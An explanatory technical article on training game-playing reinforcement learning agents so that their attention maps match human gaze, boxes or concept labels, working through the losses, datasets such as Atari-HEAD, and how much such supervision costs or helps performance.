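# Supervising the attention maps of reinforcement learning agents with human annotations, and what it costs in performance

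## What a game-playing agent learns and what an attention map shows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. When a deep neural network chooses the actions, nobody can tell from its parameters why it chose them. Many researchers now try to explain such agents, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

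Some of this work trains agents to play video games from the screen image. Their networks contain an attention map, a set of numbers that determine how much each part of the image contributes to later computation. During training, the designers penalise differences between this map and a human guide, which marks the parts of the screen that people consider important. They want people to be able to follow how the agent works. The risks are that the map comes to match the guide without governing what the agent does, and that the agent plays worse.

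### One frame of Pong

Most of the game experiments use the Atari 2600, a 1980s home console, and Pong is among its simplest games. In one example frame, the agent's green paddle is near the right edge and the opponent's brown paddle is near the left. The ball is two thirds of the way across, moving right, and slightly above the green paddle. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the agent's six actions: stay, move up or move down, each with or without the fire button, which starts play after a reset. Moving up is the sensible action in this frame.

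A policy, written π, is the rule that turns the state of the game into an action. Usually it gives probabilities. Early in training it might assign 0.4 to up, 0.4 to down and 0.2 to staying put in this frame (leaving the fire button aside). After each action the emulator, the software that imitates the console, supplies a new frame and a reward equal to the change in score. In Pong that is +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses and 0 the rest of the time. The return is the total reward over an episode. An episode of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21. Training algorithms mostly work with a discounted version,

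$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes a point scored soon worth more than the same point scored later.

The agent receives pixels and a score, with no label identifying the ball. It learns to rely on whatever in the image has helped raise the score.

### What the training optimises

DQN, the deep Q-network, learns joystick actions from raw pixels without hand-made features. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats this as a major step, and adds that a network trained on one game could not play another well. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network the last four frames, in greyscale and shrunk to 84×84 pixels, since a single still does not show which way the ball is moving. For each action the network outputs a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the discounted return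 if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The training target comes from the reward and the network's own estimate one step later:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The loss is the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). Suppose the agent moves up, receives no reward, and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.80. With γ = 0.99, the target y is 0.792. If the network's estimate for "up" was 0.60, the loss is 0.192², about 0.037, and the update raises the estimate. During training, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and otherwise takes a random one. The updates use random samples from a memory of past play, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently.

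PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the probabilities directly. It alternates between collecting a batch of play and making several passes of updates on that batch. For every action taken, the algorithm estimates an advantage Â, which measures how much better things went than a second output of the network, the state value, had predicted. Actions with positive advantage should become more likely. The danger is overshooting, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit it with a clipped objective:

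$$L^{CLIP} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

In this formula r_t is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, not the reward as before, and ε is typically 0.2. If an update raises the probability of "up" from 0.40 to 0.52, the ratio is 1.3. With an advantage of +1, the clipped term caps the gain at 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective. With an advantage of −1, the minimum is −1.3, so the penalty isn't clipped. The complete objective also subtracts the squared error of the state value and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy varied.

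Schulman and colleagues tried another brake as well, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between old and new policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution q departs from another, p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions p and q are the same, and swapping p and q changes its value. If the probabilities of up, down and stay change from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the divergence is about 0.026. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39. Attention weights that sum to one also form a distribution, so the same formula can compare an attention map with a human annotation.

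Imitation learning does not use reward. The training data are frames paired with the actions that human players took, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the human's action. If the player moved up and the policy gave "up" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training does not require playing the game, and the data stay fixed. This makes controlled comparisons easier than in reinforcement learning, where a change to the agent also changes the frames it trains on. But results from agents that copy human actions may not carry over to agents trained to maximize a score.

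### Attention weights, worked through

An attention mechanism works on patches, the squares of a grid laid over the image. *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Concept-PPO method, divides a 210×160 Atari frame into a 21×16 grid of 336 patches, each 10×10 pixels. One patch with the ball, one with the green paddle and one of empty background are enough to show the arithmetic of attention.

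The network computes two vectors for each patch, a key and a value. It also computes a query, which stands for what the current step of computation needs. The dot product of query and key measures how well they fit. Let the query be (1, 1, 1, 1), the ball's key (1, 1, 1, 1), the paddle's key (1, 1, 0, 0) and the background's key (0, 0, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by the square root of the vector length, here 2, gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each number and divides by the sum of all three:

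| Patch | Score | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Paddle | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Background | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

These weights are the attention map for this query. The network multiplies each patch's value vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on. (In self-attention every patch has a query of its own, so three patches yield a 3×3 table, and designers may average its rows to get one number per patch.)

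Because the weights sum to one, training that raises the ball's score from 2 to 3 raises its weight from 0.67 to 0.84 and lowers the other two weights, even if the keys for those patches don't change. A large weight also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. If the ball's value vector were all zeros, its patch would contribute nothing, even with a weight of 0.67.

Some attention maps don't use softmax. In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) computed a number between 0 and 1 for each location, independently of the others, and multiplied the network's features by the resulting map. As with softmax, changing the map changes the computation downstream.

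### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a measurement made from outside. The gradient-based kind takes the derivative of an output, say the score for "up", with respect to every pixel, and so estimates how much that score would move if the pixel became slightly brighter. The perturbation-based kind damages the image and watches the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), by Samuel Greydanus and colleagues, blurs one spot at a time. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) writes out the resulting score for a spot (i, j):

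$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I_t) - \pi(\tilde{I}_t) \rVert^2$$

Here π(I_t) is the policy's raw outputs on the intact frame, before they become probabilities, and the tilde marks the blurred frame. If blurring the ball moves the outputs for up, down and stay from (1.5, −0.5, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the differences are −1, 1 and 0, and the ball's score is 1. Other methods black out a patch or apply random masks. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four approaches, and the saliency map depends partly on how the frame is altered.

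Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations in Saulières's terms, because they are produced after training and don't change the policy. An attention map is harder to classify because it is part of the network, but the layers before and after it can still be opaque. Language model researchers have argued for years over whether attention weights explain anything, and Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, consider the dispute unsettled. They consider the weights least reliable in deep networks, where many inputs interact after the attention step.

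### Why anyone would supervise the map

An agent can earn a good return without learning the game as people understand it. In Pong, the programmed opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so the height of the opponent's paddle tells the agent roughly where the ball is. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents exploit this. Their PPO agents scored highly and produced sensible-looking importance maps, but failed to catch the ball once the experimenters hid the opponent. The opponent's paddle is a confounder, meaning that it predicts the right action during training but isn't what makes the action right. In imitation learning, an on-screen indicator of the player's previous action can also be a confounder.

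Hiding the opponent also shows the network a picture unlike any it trained on, so a collapse in performance is hard to interpret. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler test that leaves the brown paddle visible and freezes it only while the ball approaches the agent. This makes the game no harder for a person, but the agent's performance still drops. Across 17 games and about thirty variations, most of them simplifications, every type of agent tested lost a significant part of its score. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) gives a weaker hint from a home-made version of Pong. Agents facing an opponent that always tracked the ball were often winning with 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. When the opponent moved at random while the ball headed towards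 the agent, the baseline agent never got past 15 points in 10,000 iterations.

On Pong, importance maps hid the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues report that the maps of PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which leads viewers to think that the agent takes in everything relevant. The map was right to highlight the brown paddle, since the agent did use it. But it showed only where the information came from, so viewers had to guess what the agent did with it.

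Other maps puzzle people. The Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, yet as the ball approached, the saliency map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". The paper attributes this to the game's fully deterministic motion. Ji and colleagues object more generally that highlighted pixels do not come with the concepts people reason in. In a frame of the platform game CoinRun, a saliency map can mark the patches that matter but cannot label one as a dinosaur and another as a slime.

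Supervision addresses the second problem more directly than the first. A guide can teach a network to place the concept Ball on the patch that contains the ball. But it removes a confounder only if its annotators left the confounder out, and the annotators for Concept-PPO included the opponent among the concepts critical to Pong.

### The objective and where it came from

Ji and colleagues train the agent on a sum of two losses:

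$$L = L_{rl} + \psi\, L_{expl}$$

L_rl is the loss that the reinforcement learning algorithm already minimises; for PPO, it is the objective above with its sign reversed. The explanation loss, L_expl, grows with the distance between the agent's map and the human guide. The explanation weight, ψ ≥ 0, sets how much L_expl counts relative to L_rl. At ψ = 0 the guide has no influence. As ψ grows, the same improvement in the map can outweigh a larger increase in L_rl. Because both losses act on shared parameters, the explanation loss can steer learning towards useful parts of the screen or away from features that were helping the agent score.

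Claims about the trained agent concern human match, faithfulness or return, and each kind needs its own evidence. Human match is how closely the map agrees with what people regard as important, and L_expl optimizes this agreement directly. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what determines the action. The performance loss from supervision is the return at ψ = 0 minus the return of the same agent at a higher ψ, so it is negative if supervision helps. An agent could match the guide perfectly on the Pong frame and win 21–0 even if the information that moves its paddle reaches the output by another path through the network.

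The objective came from image classification. Rigotti and colleagues built the concept transformer, in which queries come from image patches and keys and values come from named concepts, so each attention weight ties a patch to a concept such as a bird's wing colour. They trained it on both class labels and human explanations, using the loss L = L_cls + λL_expl, where L_cls is the classification loss, λ corresponds to ψ, and L_expl is the sum of squared differences between the attention weights and the human target. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, which is close to human match. They seek faithfulness by design, since concepts contribute to the output only through a weighted sum, with no further layers to mix them. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2023) kept the same explanation loss in a later classifier.

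In these classification tests, supervising attention with human concepts either raised accuracy or left it unchanged. On 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, the results table of Rigotti and colleagues lists 76.9% accuracy without the concepts and 88.0% with them, though the gain reported in their text is only 8.2%. On a set of everyday objects, raising λ from 0 to 5 reduced the error on the concepts from 0.246 to 0.060 and left accuracy at 61.2%. For handwritten digits, the concepts added about 5% with a few hundred training images but nothing with 7,000.

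A classifier, however, trains on a fixed set of pictures, which people can annotate beforehand. A reinforcement learning agent produces new frames as it plays. There are too many to label by hand, and each barely differs from the one before. Ji and colleagues therefore applied the idea to PPO using an attention guider, a network pretrained on a small set of annotated screens, to supply the target map for every new frame.

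## Where the human guide comes from

An attention guider greatly reduces how much people have to label. Ji and colleagues trained their agents for 5 million time-steps, and at ten seconds per frame an annotator would need almost 14,000 hours to label one run. It is also hard to choose a sample of frames to label in advance, because the agent's policy determines which frames come up. A Pong agent that can't yet hit the ball sees many frames of the ball passing its paddle, and long rallies appear only once it has improved.

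Imitation learning does not need a guider, because an eye tracker can record where the players looked as they chose their actions. For either kind of agent, the human examples can be recorded gaze, boxes people draw around objects, or labels that assign concepts to patches.

### Recorded gaze

Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, tracked the eyes of four amateur players during 117 hours of play across 20 games. The tracker took 1,000 readings a second, and the dataset contains about 329 million usable gaze samples and 7.9 million actions. The tracker's error at the end of a session averaged 0.40 degrees of visual angle, or about three rows of pixels in a 210-row game frame. The dataset does not include Pong, but it does include Seaquest, Space Invaders and Enduro, three of the six games on which Ji and colleagues tested Concept-PPO.

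Each frame stayed on the screen until the player pressed a key, and holding the key down ran the game at 20 frames a second instead of the usual 60. Players need 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at full speed a key press can be paired with the wrong frame in the data. In one Breakout example, the right key press came 17 frames late. Pausing also gives players time to look at everything they need to see. One simple frame of Frostbite took a single fixation (a moment when the eye rests on one spot) and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds.

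A gaze reading is a point, but a target map needs a value for every pixel. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice and replaced each point with a Gaussian, a smooth bump whose height at distance d from the centre is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each gaze point becomes a Gaussian with a σ of one visual degree, about seven rows of the game frame. A pixel one degree from the gaze point gets 61% of the peak value, a pixel two degrees away gets 14%, and a pixel three degrees away gets 1%. If there are several fixations, their Gaussians are added together. The map is then scaled to sum to one, which makes it a probability distribution.

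The network that predicts these heatmaps takes four consecutive greyscale frames. Three convolutional layers reduce them to a small grid of features, and three deconvolutional layers expand the grid into a heatmap. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each game on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. Their training loss was the KL divergence between the human heatmap and the predicted one. It penalises values near zero where the player looked much more heavily than it penalises some probability spread over places where the player didn't look, so it favours slightly blurred maps.

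### How accurate the predicted gaze is

The main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random pixel the player looked at has a higher predicted value than a random pixel the player did not look at, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two pixels the player looked at have predicted values of 0.9 and 0.4, and three the player did not look at have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six pairs with one pixel from each group, five are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83.

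The networks averaged 0.971 over the 20 games. For comparison, on Seaquest a map of whatever was moving scored 0.742, and a classic model of eye-catching contrast and orientation scored 0.345. The latter is worse than chance, so Seaquest players mostly looked away from the parts of the screen that stand out.

AUC is a lenient measure for this purpose, though. It depends only on the order of the values, and most of an Atari screen is easy to rule out. A broad smear over the right area can score nearly as well as a sharp peak. Zhang and colleagues also report normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) and the correlation coefficient, which are harder to satisfy. To compute NSS, one rescales the predicted map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places where the player looked. The correlation compares the predicted and human heatmaps pixel by pixel. These are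 the results for the games with the highest and lowest AUC and two in between:

| Game | AUC | NSS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 0.988 | 8.42 | 0.70 |
| Space Invaders | 0.982 | 6.57 | 0.60 |
| Seaquest | 0.964 | 6.35 | 0.55 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.945 | 4.67 | 0.45 |
| Random prediction | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

For Ms. Pac-Man, the predicted gaze map has a high AUC but a correlation of 0.45, which corresponds to only about a fifth of the variance. Some of the prediction error is probably unavoidable, since the same player wouldn't look at exactly the same spots if the frame came up again. But training an agent to match the map uses its actual values, so the correlation is a better measure of the target's quality than the AUC.

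Zhang and colleagues advise splitting the data before shuffling it, because neighbouring frames and gaze positions are so alike that shuffling first puts near-copies of training frames into the test set. Even with a clean split, the test measures accuracy only on frames from human play. The agent needs a guide for the frames it generates itself, and nobody has gaze recordings for those. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) used similar predictors to compare human and agent attention maps on six games, and it calls the predictor's accuracy critical to a meaningful comparison.

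Some evidence suggests that gaze carries information about decisions. In an imitation learning test, Zhang and colleagues masked the policy network's input with the predicted heatmap, and the network became 7% better on average at predicting the human's action. The gain was 19% on Alien and on Name This Game, where many relevant objects share the screen and the player's current target is hard to guess without gaze data.

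### Adding past and future gaze

A heatmap of one frame's gaze leaves out whatever the player looked at a moment earlier and still has in mind. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, a method for imitation learning, built a mask that includes gaze from neighbouring frames:

$$\bar{g}_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal{N}\left([x_{i+j},\, y_{i+j}],\ \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\right)$$

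Here i is the current frame, j counts frames into the past or future, and (x, y) is the gaze position. 𝒩 is a two-dimensional Gaussian centered on that position, and I is the identity matrix, which makes the bump round. γ sets the bump's width. Because α and β are below 1, gaze from more distant frames produces fainter and wider bumps. Banayeeanzade and colleagues then rescale the sum to run from 0 to 1.

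For Atari they used α = 0.7, β = 0.99 and γ = 15. The widening is slight, with the standard deviation growing from 15 to only about 16.6 ten frames away. The fading has a much larger effect. If the player's eyes rest on the ball for five frames centred on the current one, the weights there add up to 1 + 2(0.7) + 2(0.49) = 3.38. A spot that the eyes only crossed three frames ago gets a weight of 0.343, about a tenth as much. The mask thus gives more weight to fixations than to the quick jumps between them, without a separate step to tell them apart.

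The masks include future gaze because people tend to look at objects that are about to matter. Future gaze is available during training because the data is recorded. A reinforcement learning agent's new frames have no gaze data, but designers could train a guider to predict such masks.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of their own data over 15 games because plain imitation of the Atari-HEAD players had scored poorly in preliminary experiments. They suggest that those players may have played suboptimally. This seems inconsistent with Zhang and colleagues' figures, which show human scores comparable to or better than world records in eight games. An imitator can also score poorly because its own mistakes take it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. The disagreement is about the players' actions more than their gaze.

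Recording gaze for every frame may not be necessary. On Seaquest and Demon Attack, the imitation agents still performed reasonably well when the researchers used all the recorded actions but only 20% of the gaze data.

### Boxes and concept labels

Drawing boxes requires no eye tracker. A person pauses a recording and drags rectangles over the important objects, and tracking software can suggest boxes for the next frames. The resulting map is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside. Unlike a gaze heatmap, it isn't a probability distribution, and it gives a slow, distant enemy the same value as one about to collide with the player.

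The labels for Concept-PPO also record what kind of object is present, which a box doesn't. For each frame, Ji and colleagues define a matrix with one row per patch and one column per concept. An entry is 1 if the agent is expected to consider that patch and associate it with that concept, and 0 otherwise. Pong has three concepts, Player, Ball and Opponent, so the 336 patches of a 210×160 frame give a matrix of 1,008 entries.

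Take the Pong frame with the ball two thirds of the way across and slightly above the green paddle. Number the rows of patches from 0 to 20 and the columns from 0 to 15. Suppose the ball fits inside one patch and each paddle stretches over two. Part of the matrix then looks like this:

| Patch (row, column) | Player | Ball | Opponent | Mask label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
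| 10, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11, 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column, the mask label, is 1 if the patch has any concept and 0 otherwise. Concept-PPO uses it to teach the network which patches to ignore. In this frame, five patches are labelled 1 and the other 331 are labelled 0. The patches showing the score at the top of the screen are labelled 0 because the annotators did not count the score as critical to the game, so the matrix reflects their judgement of relevance as well as the positions of objects.

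### Pretraining the guider

The attention guider learns from game screens paired with their label matrices to predict the matrix for an unlabeled screen. During reinforcement learning, the explanation loss uses the guider's matrix for each new frame as the ground truth. If the guider labels lasers as aliens in Space Invaders, the explanation loss trains the agent to make the same mistake.

Ji and colleagues describe the training set only as "a few annotated game frames". They don't report how many frames were annotated or how accurate the guider is on other frames. A small set could well be enough for Pong, where the ball looks the same in every frame. But without those two numbers, readers can't work out how much labour the method saves or how many of the guider's errors the agent inherits.

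A guider may fail on screens unlike its training examples. Enduro, a racing game, moves from daylight into snow, fog and night as the race goes on. A guider trained on daytime frames may not find the other cars after dark, and a poor agent would rarely get far enough to reveal the problem. The same risk applies to gaze predictors. Most of the Atari-HEAD recordings come from the first 15 minutes of a game, with competent people playing, so they contain few late stages and few of the clumsy situations that a beginner agent gets into.

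### What people attend to without looking

Gaze data records where the eyes point, but people also use parts of the screen they aren't looking at. They notice movement at the edge of vision, and a driver can keep track of a car in the next lane without looking straight at it, though an eye tracker would record no gaze there. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, played at full speed. The player was looking at a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken. A heatmap from the first moment would mark the red car but not the pink one.

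Gaze also leaves out what a player remembers. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine has limited oxygen, a player can check the gauge once, remember roughly how much is left, and act on that for a long time. In the GABRIL mask, a glance loses more than 97% of its weight within ten frames, which is a second or less at the frame rates its players saw.

People also make the opposite error and look at things that don't affect their decision. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument that confounders never influence an expert's gaze, but they concede that this does not always hold. During recording, they told players to look only at the monitor and discarded episodes in which a player was distracted.

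Concept labels avoid most of these problems, because an annotator can mark the pink car whether or not anyone looked at it. But the ball in Pong gets a 1 whether it is flying away from the agent or about to arrive, and the empty spot where it will land gets a 0, although a good player may well be watching that spot. The labels also depend on the annotators' judgment. In the tank game BattleZone, they omitted the cross hair, which most participants in the later user study considered important.

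### Labels without annotators

Language models can supply some of the human knowledge. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025) trained agents that choose actions partly through logical rules, such as moving right when the player is left of a ladder. The agent has to learn what "left of" means in each game. Since human feedback during training is expensive, the researchers asked a language model to write a short Python function for each relation. For the platform game Kangaroo, one function returns true if the player is to the left of the ladder and at most 8 units above or below it. An extra loss penalises differences between this function and the agent's version of the relation. The loss's influence can fade during training, because a generic idea of "left" is not necessarily the one that works in the game.

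These functions describe relations between objects and do not identify regions of the screen. They take the objects' positions as given. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied these positions by reading them from the console's memory. The same readings could in principle be used to label the patches for Ball or Opponent on every frame, so people would only need to choose the concepts.

*CGGT*, an anonymous preprint on reinforcement learning for robot arms, takes its labels from a simulator, which can identify exactly which pixels belong to a cube or a gripper. Every training frame therefore has an exact label without anyone annotating it by hand. A network learns from these labels to predict a mask of the relevant objects from depth images, and the agent receives the colour image with everything else blanked out. On a real robot, where there are no simulator labels, the trained network produces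 the mask.

Someone still has to decide which objects are relevant, and *CGGT* tested what happens when that choice is wrong. When the visual labels covered the best set of objects, the agent's average return across eleven tasks was 310 in the training scenes and 203 in scenes with the strongest changes of texture, lighting and colour. Labelling unnecessary objects as well, such as the robot's base, cut the return in the altered scenes to 120 but left the training return at 310, so the training return did not reveal the mistake. Leaving out necessary objects lowered the return to 269 in the training scenes and 147 in the altered ones. Standard deviations in the altered scenes were between 67 and 99, so the exact sizes of the drops there are uncertain, but both mistakes lowered the return at all three levels of visual change that the preprint tested.

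## How the explanation loss works

Several formulas can measure the distance between the agent's map and the human guide, and the choice of formula determines which mismatches add most to the loss. The map's location in the network determines which parameters the loss changes, so a badly placed loss can improve the map without changing how the agent acts.

### Squared error

The simplest formula averages the squared differences over the N pixels or patches:

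$$L_{expl} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-g_i)^2$$

where a_i is the value of the agent's map at position i and g_i is the guide's value there. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used it in two of the methods they tested on reinforcement learning agents. The guide is a map of boxes (g_i is 1 inside them), drawn by a human trainer or, in most experiments, by a program standing in for one. Attention-Align compares these boxes with a map from an attention module inside the agent's network. Ex-AGIL trains a separate network to predict the boxes. In both, the penalty is two-sided: a value of 0.4 on the background costs 0.16, and so does a value of 0.6 inside a box, which is too low by 0.4.

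GABRIL, the imitation learning method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, also uses squared error. Its network has no attention mechanism, so the researchers build a map from the output of the last convolutional layer. They take the absolute value of every activation, average over the channels at each location, apply a softmax and enlarge the result to the size of the image. The softmax makes the values sum to one before the enlargement, but the gaze mask has a peak of 1 and can cover a wide area. The two therefore generally can't match exactly. Without the enlargement, for example, the squared error for a four-patch mask of (1, 0.4, 0.2, 0) is lowest when the map is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), which puts nothing on the third patch even though the mask includes it.

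### KL divergence and the coverage loss

Other methods use KL divergence, for which both maps must sum to one. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, trained robot arms by imitation, with policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They recorded the operators' gaze on the robot's own camera feed, turned it into a heatmap and added up the heat within each patch to get a guide G. With S for the policy's attention weights, their loss before weighting is

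$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,S) = \sum_j G_j \log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, proposed a coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) for imitation learning on Atari. They had noticed that a PPO agent playing Breakout relied on more of the screen than a gaze predictor marked. Gaze on a region suggests that it matters, they reasoned, but a lack of gaze doesn't show that it is irrelevant. Their loss is

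$$L_{CGL} = \sum_i g_i \log\frac{g_i+\epsilon}{a_i+\epsilon},\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

where i runs over the locations in the map, g is the gaze heatmap scaled to sum to one, f is the output of the last convolutional layer squeezed from many channels into one, and a is the softmax of f. The constant ε, 2.2204 × 10⁻¹⁶, keeps the logarithm finite. Apart from ε, this is the same KL divergence as in *GazeAct*, applied to convolutional features instead of attention weights. Saran and colleagues describe it as penalising a network that neglects what the player looked at, with no penalty for activity elsewhere. That is only half right.

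### What misplaced attention costs

Take four patches with a guide of (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). They could be the ball and the agent's paddle in Pong, followed by two patches of background. The agent's attention is (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1). The squared differences are 0.09, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.075. The KL divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1}\approx 0.72$$

The background patches drop out of this sum because their guide values are zero. The next table moves the background attention around and then reduces it:

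| Agent's attention | Mean squared error | KL(guide, attention) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.72 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.064 | 0.72 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0) | 0.095 | 0.72 |
| (0.64, 0.16, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.011 | 0.25 |

In the first three rows, half of the attention is on the background. Squared error depends on how that half is split between the two background patches, but KL divergence doesn't, and in this sense the coverage loss is one-sided. KL divergence still depends on the total attention on the background, because the weights sum to one and any attention there is missing from the ball and the paddle. In the last row, the background's share drops to 0.2 and the KL divergence falls by almost two thirds.

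The two effects can be separated. Let m be the total attention on the patches that the guide marks, and let q be the way those patches divide it, rescaled to sum to one. Then

$$KL(g\,\|\,a) = -\ln m + KL(g\,\|\,q)$$

In the first row, m is 0.5 and q is (0.8, 0.2), so the two terms are 0.69 and 0.03. Almost all of the loss comes from attention outside the guide, which the coverage loss was not supposed to penalize.

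Squared error can even penalize misplaced attention less than the KL divergence does. Pong's grid has 336 patches. If half of the attention is spread evenly over 334 background patches, it adds only 0.00075 to the sum of squared differences, compared with 0.25 if that half all falls on one background patch. In both cases, it adds 0.69 to the KL divergence.

A strictly one-sided loss would need a map whose values are independent of each other, such as the numbers between 0 and 1 that Itaya and colleagues computed for each location. The coverage formula would then not penalise attention on the background. But the network could minimise the loss by setting the entire map to 1, without learning where to look from the guide. Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence causes the opposite problem, because any attention on a patch where the guide is exactly zero would make the loss infinite.

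The formulas also differ in how strongly they act on a neglected object. With a softmax, the gradient of the KL loss with respect to a patch's score is a_i − g_i. In the example, this is −0.3 for the ball and −0.2 for the paddle, so the KL loss raises the paddle's score about two thirds as strongly as the ball's. The gradient of the squared error has an extra factor of a_i, the attention the patch already gets. Because the paddle gets little attention, squared error raises its score only about a sixth as strongly as the ball's. If the network gave the paddle almost no attention, squared error would hardly correct it, while the KL loss would correct it at nearly full strength.

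Values of ψ from different papers are not comparable because the formulas have such different scales. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for simulated driving. Saran and colleagues multiply the imitation loss by 1 − α and the coverage loss by α, which is equivalent to setting ψ = α/(1 − α). For ordinary imitation learning, they tried α from 0.01 to 0.9, which corresponds to ψ from about 0.01 to 9.

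### Which parameters the loss changes

Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss. A parameter that plays no part in producing the map gets no gradient from the explanation loss. Suppose that an encoder with parameters θ_e turns the frame into features h, and that the action layers, with parameters θ_a, turn those features into an action. If the map depends only on h, then

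$$\frac{\partial L_{expl}}{\partial \theta_a}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{expl}}{\partial \theta_e}=\frac{\partial L_{expl}}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta_e}$$

GABRIL and the coverage loss both fit this description. In both, supervising the map trains the convolutional layers, while only the ordinary imitation loss trains the layers that choose the action. The map summarises the features but does not multiply them, so it is not an attention map in the strict sense. Strong activity at the ball's location need not affect the action. For example, if two channels there have activations of 6 and 4, their average is 5, which is high, but action layers that weight them by 2 and −3 get 2 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 0.

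The coverage loss has another possible loophole. A filter combines many channels into one by computing a weighted sum at each location. If training could adjust the filter's weights, it could lower the loss partly by changing them, while changing the features that the policy uses less. Saran and colleagues say their method adds no learnable parameters, so the weights are presumably fixed. They also acknowledge that a good map at the supervised layer shows only that this layer behaves as expected, and they check the whole network separately by blurring the image.

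Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy is robust to confounders if the confounders don't affect the expert's gaze and the encoder's features can be recovered from the gaze map alone. They don't want the second condition to hold in practice, because an encoder that kept only the information in the gaze map would lack much of what the agent needs to choose well. Robustness alone is not enough, since a policy that always takes the same action is also robust. Their actual network therefore keeps other features, so the proof doesn't cover it.

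The loss in *GazeAct* acts on attention weights, which multiply what the network passes on from each image patch. The weights come from the final layer that combines vision and language, where a query based on the instruction is compared with a key for each patch. The gradient flows back through the queries and keys to earlier layers, but it doesn't reach that layer's value vectors or the later layers that produce the movement. The link to the action is closer than in GABRIL, but a patch with a high weight still contributes almost nothing if its value vector is near zero. In a deep network, earlier layers may also have mixed information between patches, so attention to the patch with the cup can carry information about the table.

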